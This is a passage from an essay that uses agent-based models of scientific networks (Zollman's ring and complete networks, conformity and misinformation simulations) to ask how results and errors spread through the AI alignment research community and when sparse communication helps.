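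A team deciding whether to give up on a method faces something like the model's choice between two options, but a forum's front page offers many research directions at once. In Zollman's model, researchers who give up on the new treatment go back to an old one, which teaches them nothing about the new one. An alignment researcher who leaves interpretability for control might learn something there that makes interpretability look promising again. But even with many options, seeing less of each other's work can sometimes help. Zollman's survey describes experiments in which this was true of some groups searching a large space of possible solutions.

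Finally, someone with a permanent desk in Berkeley may keep the same neighbours for years, while LessWrong's feed can show a reader different authors every day. The model also has no newcomers, so an approach that everyone has dropped stays dropped. At the 21% growth rate from the 2025 headcount, a field of 600 technical researchers would gain about 126 more in a year. Any of them could take up an abandoned approach, unless they already believe, from a mentor or a reading list, that it failed.

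### Why density misleads

In Zollman's ring, each person has two contacts no matter how many people there are. With *N* people, its density is therefore

$$\frac{2}{N-1}$$

| People | Density of a ring | Contacts each person needs for 22% density |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 2 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 22 |
| 600 | 0.33% | 133 |
| 1,815 | 0.11% | 403 |

The last row is for a network the size of the Columbia students' co-authorship network. To be as dense as a ring of ten, a network that size would need an average of 403 co-authors per person. Even Newman's high-energy physicists averaged only 173.

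The students' network has a density of at least 0.45%, so it could be almost 50 times sparser than the ring of ten. But its authors average at least eight co-authors, at least four times as many contacts as people in the ring, who have two each. We can't tell from either comparison whether a misleading result would reach most of the field before someone corrected it.

### How long a result takes to reach most of the field

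A better comparison is between the time a result takes to reach most researchers and the time they take to choose their next project. This comparison means the same thing in a group of ten as in a field of a thousand.

Suppose seven researchers form a chain in which each has written a paper with the next. If co-authors talk once a month and pass on what they have heard, a result takes about six months to get from the first researcher to the seventh. But if the first posts it on the Alignment Forum on Monday and the others check the site daily, the seventh will have read it by Tuesday. A map of their joint papers would look the same in both cases.

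In practice, only some people would read the post that day, and others would hear about it from colleagues. Suppose a share *p* of researchers read it, the readers are scattered at random through the field, and everyone talks to ten colleagues that week. If the readers all mention the post, the share who know of the result by the end of the week is

$$1-(1-p)^{11}$$

The exponent is 11 because a person misses the news only if they and all ten of their colleagues missed the post. If 5% of researchers read the post, 43% of the field hears the result within a week. If 10% read it, 69% do, and if 20% read it, 91% do. So most of a field can hear the same news within days, even if each person talks to only ten colleagues.

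These figures are probably too high. Readers are likely to cluster in the same offices, which leaves other groups with nobody to tell them about the post. People may also want to hear a claim more than once before they act on it. If 10% read the post, about 65% of the others have at least one colleague who read it, but only 26% have two or more. Zollman's survey cites some evidence that ideas on social media need this kind of repetition to spread, though researchers disagree about it. The value of *p* for an alignment post is unknown.

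### When sparse communication stops helping

If a misleading result reaches most of the field within a week, the harm depends partly on how hard the question is. To find out how much, Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with many other settings. They raised the better option's success rate from 0.501 to as much as 0.7, varied the number of attempts per round from one to several thousand, and tried groups of 4 to 100 people. They ran each combination at least 10,000 times and compared the ring with the complete network.

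With ten researchers each making 1,000 attempts per round, the ring's accuracy was less than two percentage points higher than the complete network's when the better option succeeded 51% of the time. This advantage disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups, but grew when researchers made fewer attempts per round. The complete network was never more accurate than the ring in these simulations.

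In 2007, Zollman claimed that the networks would rank the same at any setting. In his 2025 survey, he cites Rosenstock and colleagues and accepts that preserving a variety of approaches matters only when the problem is difficult.

Rosenstock and colleagues studied groups of up to 100 people, but a short calculation suggests what would happen in a field of 1,000. In a complete network at Zollman's settings, with half the group testing the better option, the combined results of one round have about a 44% chance of favoring the worse option in a group of 10, 33% in a group of 100 and 8% in a group of 1,000. If all alignment researchers were working on the same question and sharing complete results, communicating less would mostly slow them down.

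Alignment researchers work on many questions. If 600 technical researchers were divided evenly among 60 approaches, only ten would be producing evidence about each one, however many others read it. A group of ten is small enough for the ring network's advantage to matter. Some alignment experiments also involve very few attempts, since a team that can afford to train only one large model gets one result. Small groups and few attempts both bring the field closer to the conditions in which sparse communication helped. It is harder to judge whether the approaches differ only slightly in promise, because researchers have few shared standards for deciding when one has worked.

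Rosenstock and colleagues also doubt that ignoring good evidence is the best protection. They would prefer researchers who keep investigating an approach that looks worse, or a community that demands more data before giving up on one. A model by Erick Kummerfeld and Zollman supports the first suggestion. Its eight researchers usually pick the option with the best record so far, but sometimes try the other one. The ring performed better when they did this 5% of the time, but the complete network performed better when they did it 35% of the time.

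### Models of real research networks

These simulations all use invented networks. Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, ran the same kind of model on the email network of a European research institution, with 1,005 people and 24,929 one-way ties, about 2.5% of those possible. When everyone reported honestly, average confidence in the better option typically took about 1,250 rounds to reach 0.7. When the ten people with the most outgoing ties deliberately reported the opposite of what they found, it took 2,000.

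Ten people are only 1% of that institution, so a few widely read researchers can delay a large community considerably. However, Ball and colleagues ran only ten simulations of each kind. They also didn't add or remove ties to see whether a sparser institution would have been more accurate, so their work doesn't test Zollman's main finding on a real network.

Nobody seems to have run such a model on alignment researchers, but these simulations can use real data. *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* (2019) combines publication records and studies of peer review in a model of how to fund science. An alignment version could use reading records from LessWrong and the start and finish dates of projects.

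Another way to check a finding is to test whether it holds in models built on different principles. Šešelja recommends this for the claim that a lot of interaction can impede inquiry. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2016), for example, simulates 10 to 100 agents who exchange arguments about two or three theories. They share everything they know within their research group, but tell outsiders only about recent findings on the theory they are pursuing, as a scientist does in a paper. According to Zollman's survey, Borg and colleagues found with models of this type that whether communication helps depends on how agents share information and whether they pass on arguments against their own position.

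### Unchecked and unpublished results

The simulated researchers in Zollman's model also constantly repeat each other's trials, so later batches outweigh a misleading one unless everyone stops too soon. Alignment researchers may repeat each other's work much less. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie, includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Four were on training models with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-teaming study of its central claim.

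With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie is extending the study to at least 30 papers and adding a second person to code them. If the larger sample also contains no independent checks, the upper limit will fall to about 11%.

The test is also strict, because a paper can seldom cite a replication of a result it is announcing for the first time. A finding that other teams confirmed a year later would still count as unverified. The pilot therefore suggests that alignment results usually reach their first readers unchecked, but it does not suggest that they stay unchecked. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations or remaining risks.

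Readers can limit the damage from unchecked results by giving all reports less weight, but the group may then take longer to find the right answer. Ball and colleagues simulated this with 64 people who were all connected to one another. With honest reports, the group chose the better option in 97.8% of runs. When about half the members passed on results no better than coin tosses and everyone believed them, the figure fell to 86.2%. When everyone instead discounted all reports in line with the known share of bad ones, the group was right in 97.7% of the runs that reached agreement, but the median time to the right answer nearly doubled, from 321 rounds to 610.

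If someone finds a mistake, the correction may not reach everyone who heard the original claim. Zollman's survey describes a model in which a retraction spreads less widely than the false claim did, because only people who believed the claim are interested in its retraction. A forum makes this easier to fix, because a critic can comment directly under the post, but someone who heard the claim over lunch has no reason to check the post.

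Some results never spread. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* observes that secrecy is increasingly concentrated in companies, where confidentiality surrounds the most capable systems. Staff at OpenAI have described similar limits on what they could publish. Suppose public experiments make a method look hopeless, but a company has privately found that it works on larger models. Outsiders might all abandon the method. More ties among them wouldn't help, because none of them has the company's evidence to share.

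### Agreement without dense ties

Researchers can also agree without sharing much evidence. In an example from Zollman's survey, people each draw three marbles from a bag, then announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The first person draws mostly red and says "red". The second draws two blue and one red, but knows the first drew at least two red. Together, the two draws are either tied or favour red, so the second person also says "red". Anyone later who draws two blue and one red will do the same.

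A long line of people may then agree largely because of what the first one drew. If they had shown each other their marbles, they could have noticed that most of them had drawn blue. Groups in laboratory experiments make roughly this mistake. Something similar could happen under a forum post if commenters give their verdicts on a research approach without sharing their evidence.

Social pressure can have the same effect even when people have seen the evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, changed Zollman's model so that researchers also care about doing what their contacts do. A researcher values an approach at

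$$k(\text{contacts using it} - \text{contacts using the other}) + \text{expected success rate}$$

where *k* is the strength of the wish to conform. Suppose a researcher expects one approach to succeed 55% of the time and another 50%, but all their contacts use the second. With two contacts, the researcher gives in if *k* is above 0.0125. With ten, a *k* above 0.0025 is enough.

More ties add pressure in this model only because the formula uses the number of contacts. When Weatherall and O'Connor used the share of contacts instead, so that two unanimous colleagues exerted as much pressure as ten, they got essentially the same overall results. A researcher can therefore feel this pressure in a sparse network too.

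In general, conformity made it harder for the group to agree on the truth, and in some networks it produced lasting polarisation. A reader later found an error in the paper, but the corrected version of *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) reaches the same general conclusion. The researcher in the example never stops believing that the first approach is better, and would say so in an anonymous survey, even though they have stopped producing evidence about it.

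Funding can lead researchers to work on similar topics even if they have never heard of each other. If the only available grants were for interpretability, a thousand isolated researchers might all propose interpretability projects. Funders have already influenced which mentors MATS could support.

Researchers may also converge because they have the same goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes Philip Kitcher's argument that scientists who care only about finding the truth might all pursue whichever line of research looks best at first. A desire for fame could spread them out by giving some a reason to leave the dominant line. Alignment researchers who all want to prevent the same catastrophe, and expect it soon, might be especially likely to crowd into one approach.

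If researchers leave an approach because of misleading evidence or social pressure, reducing communication might help, but it would do little if they leave because they share a funder or a goal. The order of events could help tell these causes apart. If a discouraging result drives people away, those who read it first should leave first. If funding drives them away, they should leave after grant decisions, whether or not they read the result. If social pressure is the cause, some will still privately rate the approach highly after they stop working on it. Google DeepMind's partial retreat from mechanistic interpretability would be a good test case. Someone could ask the researchers who left the area afterwards what they had read, who had funded them and whether they still thought the work was promising.
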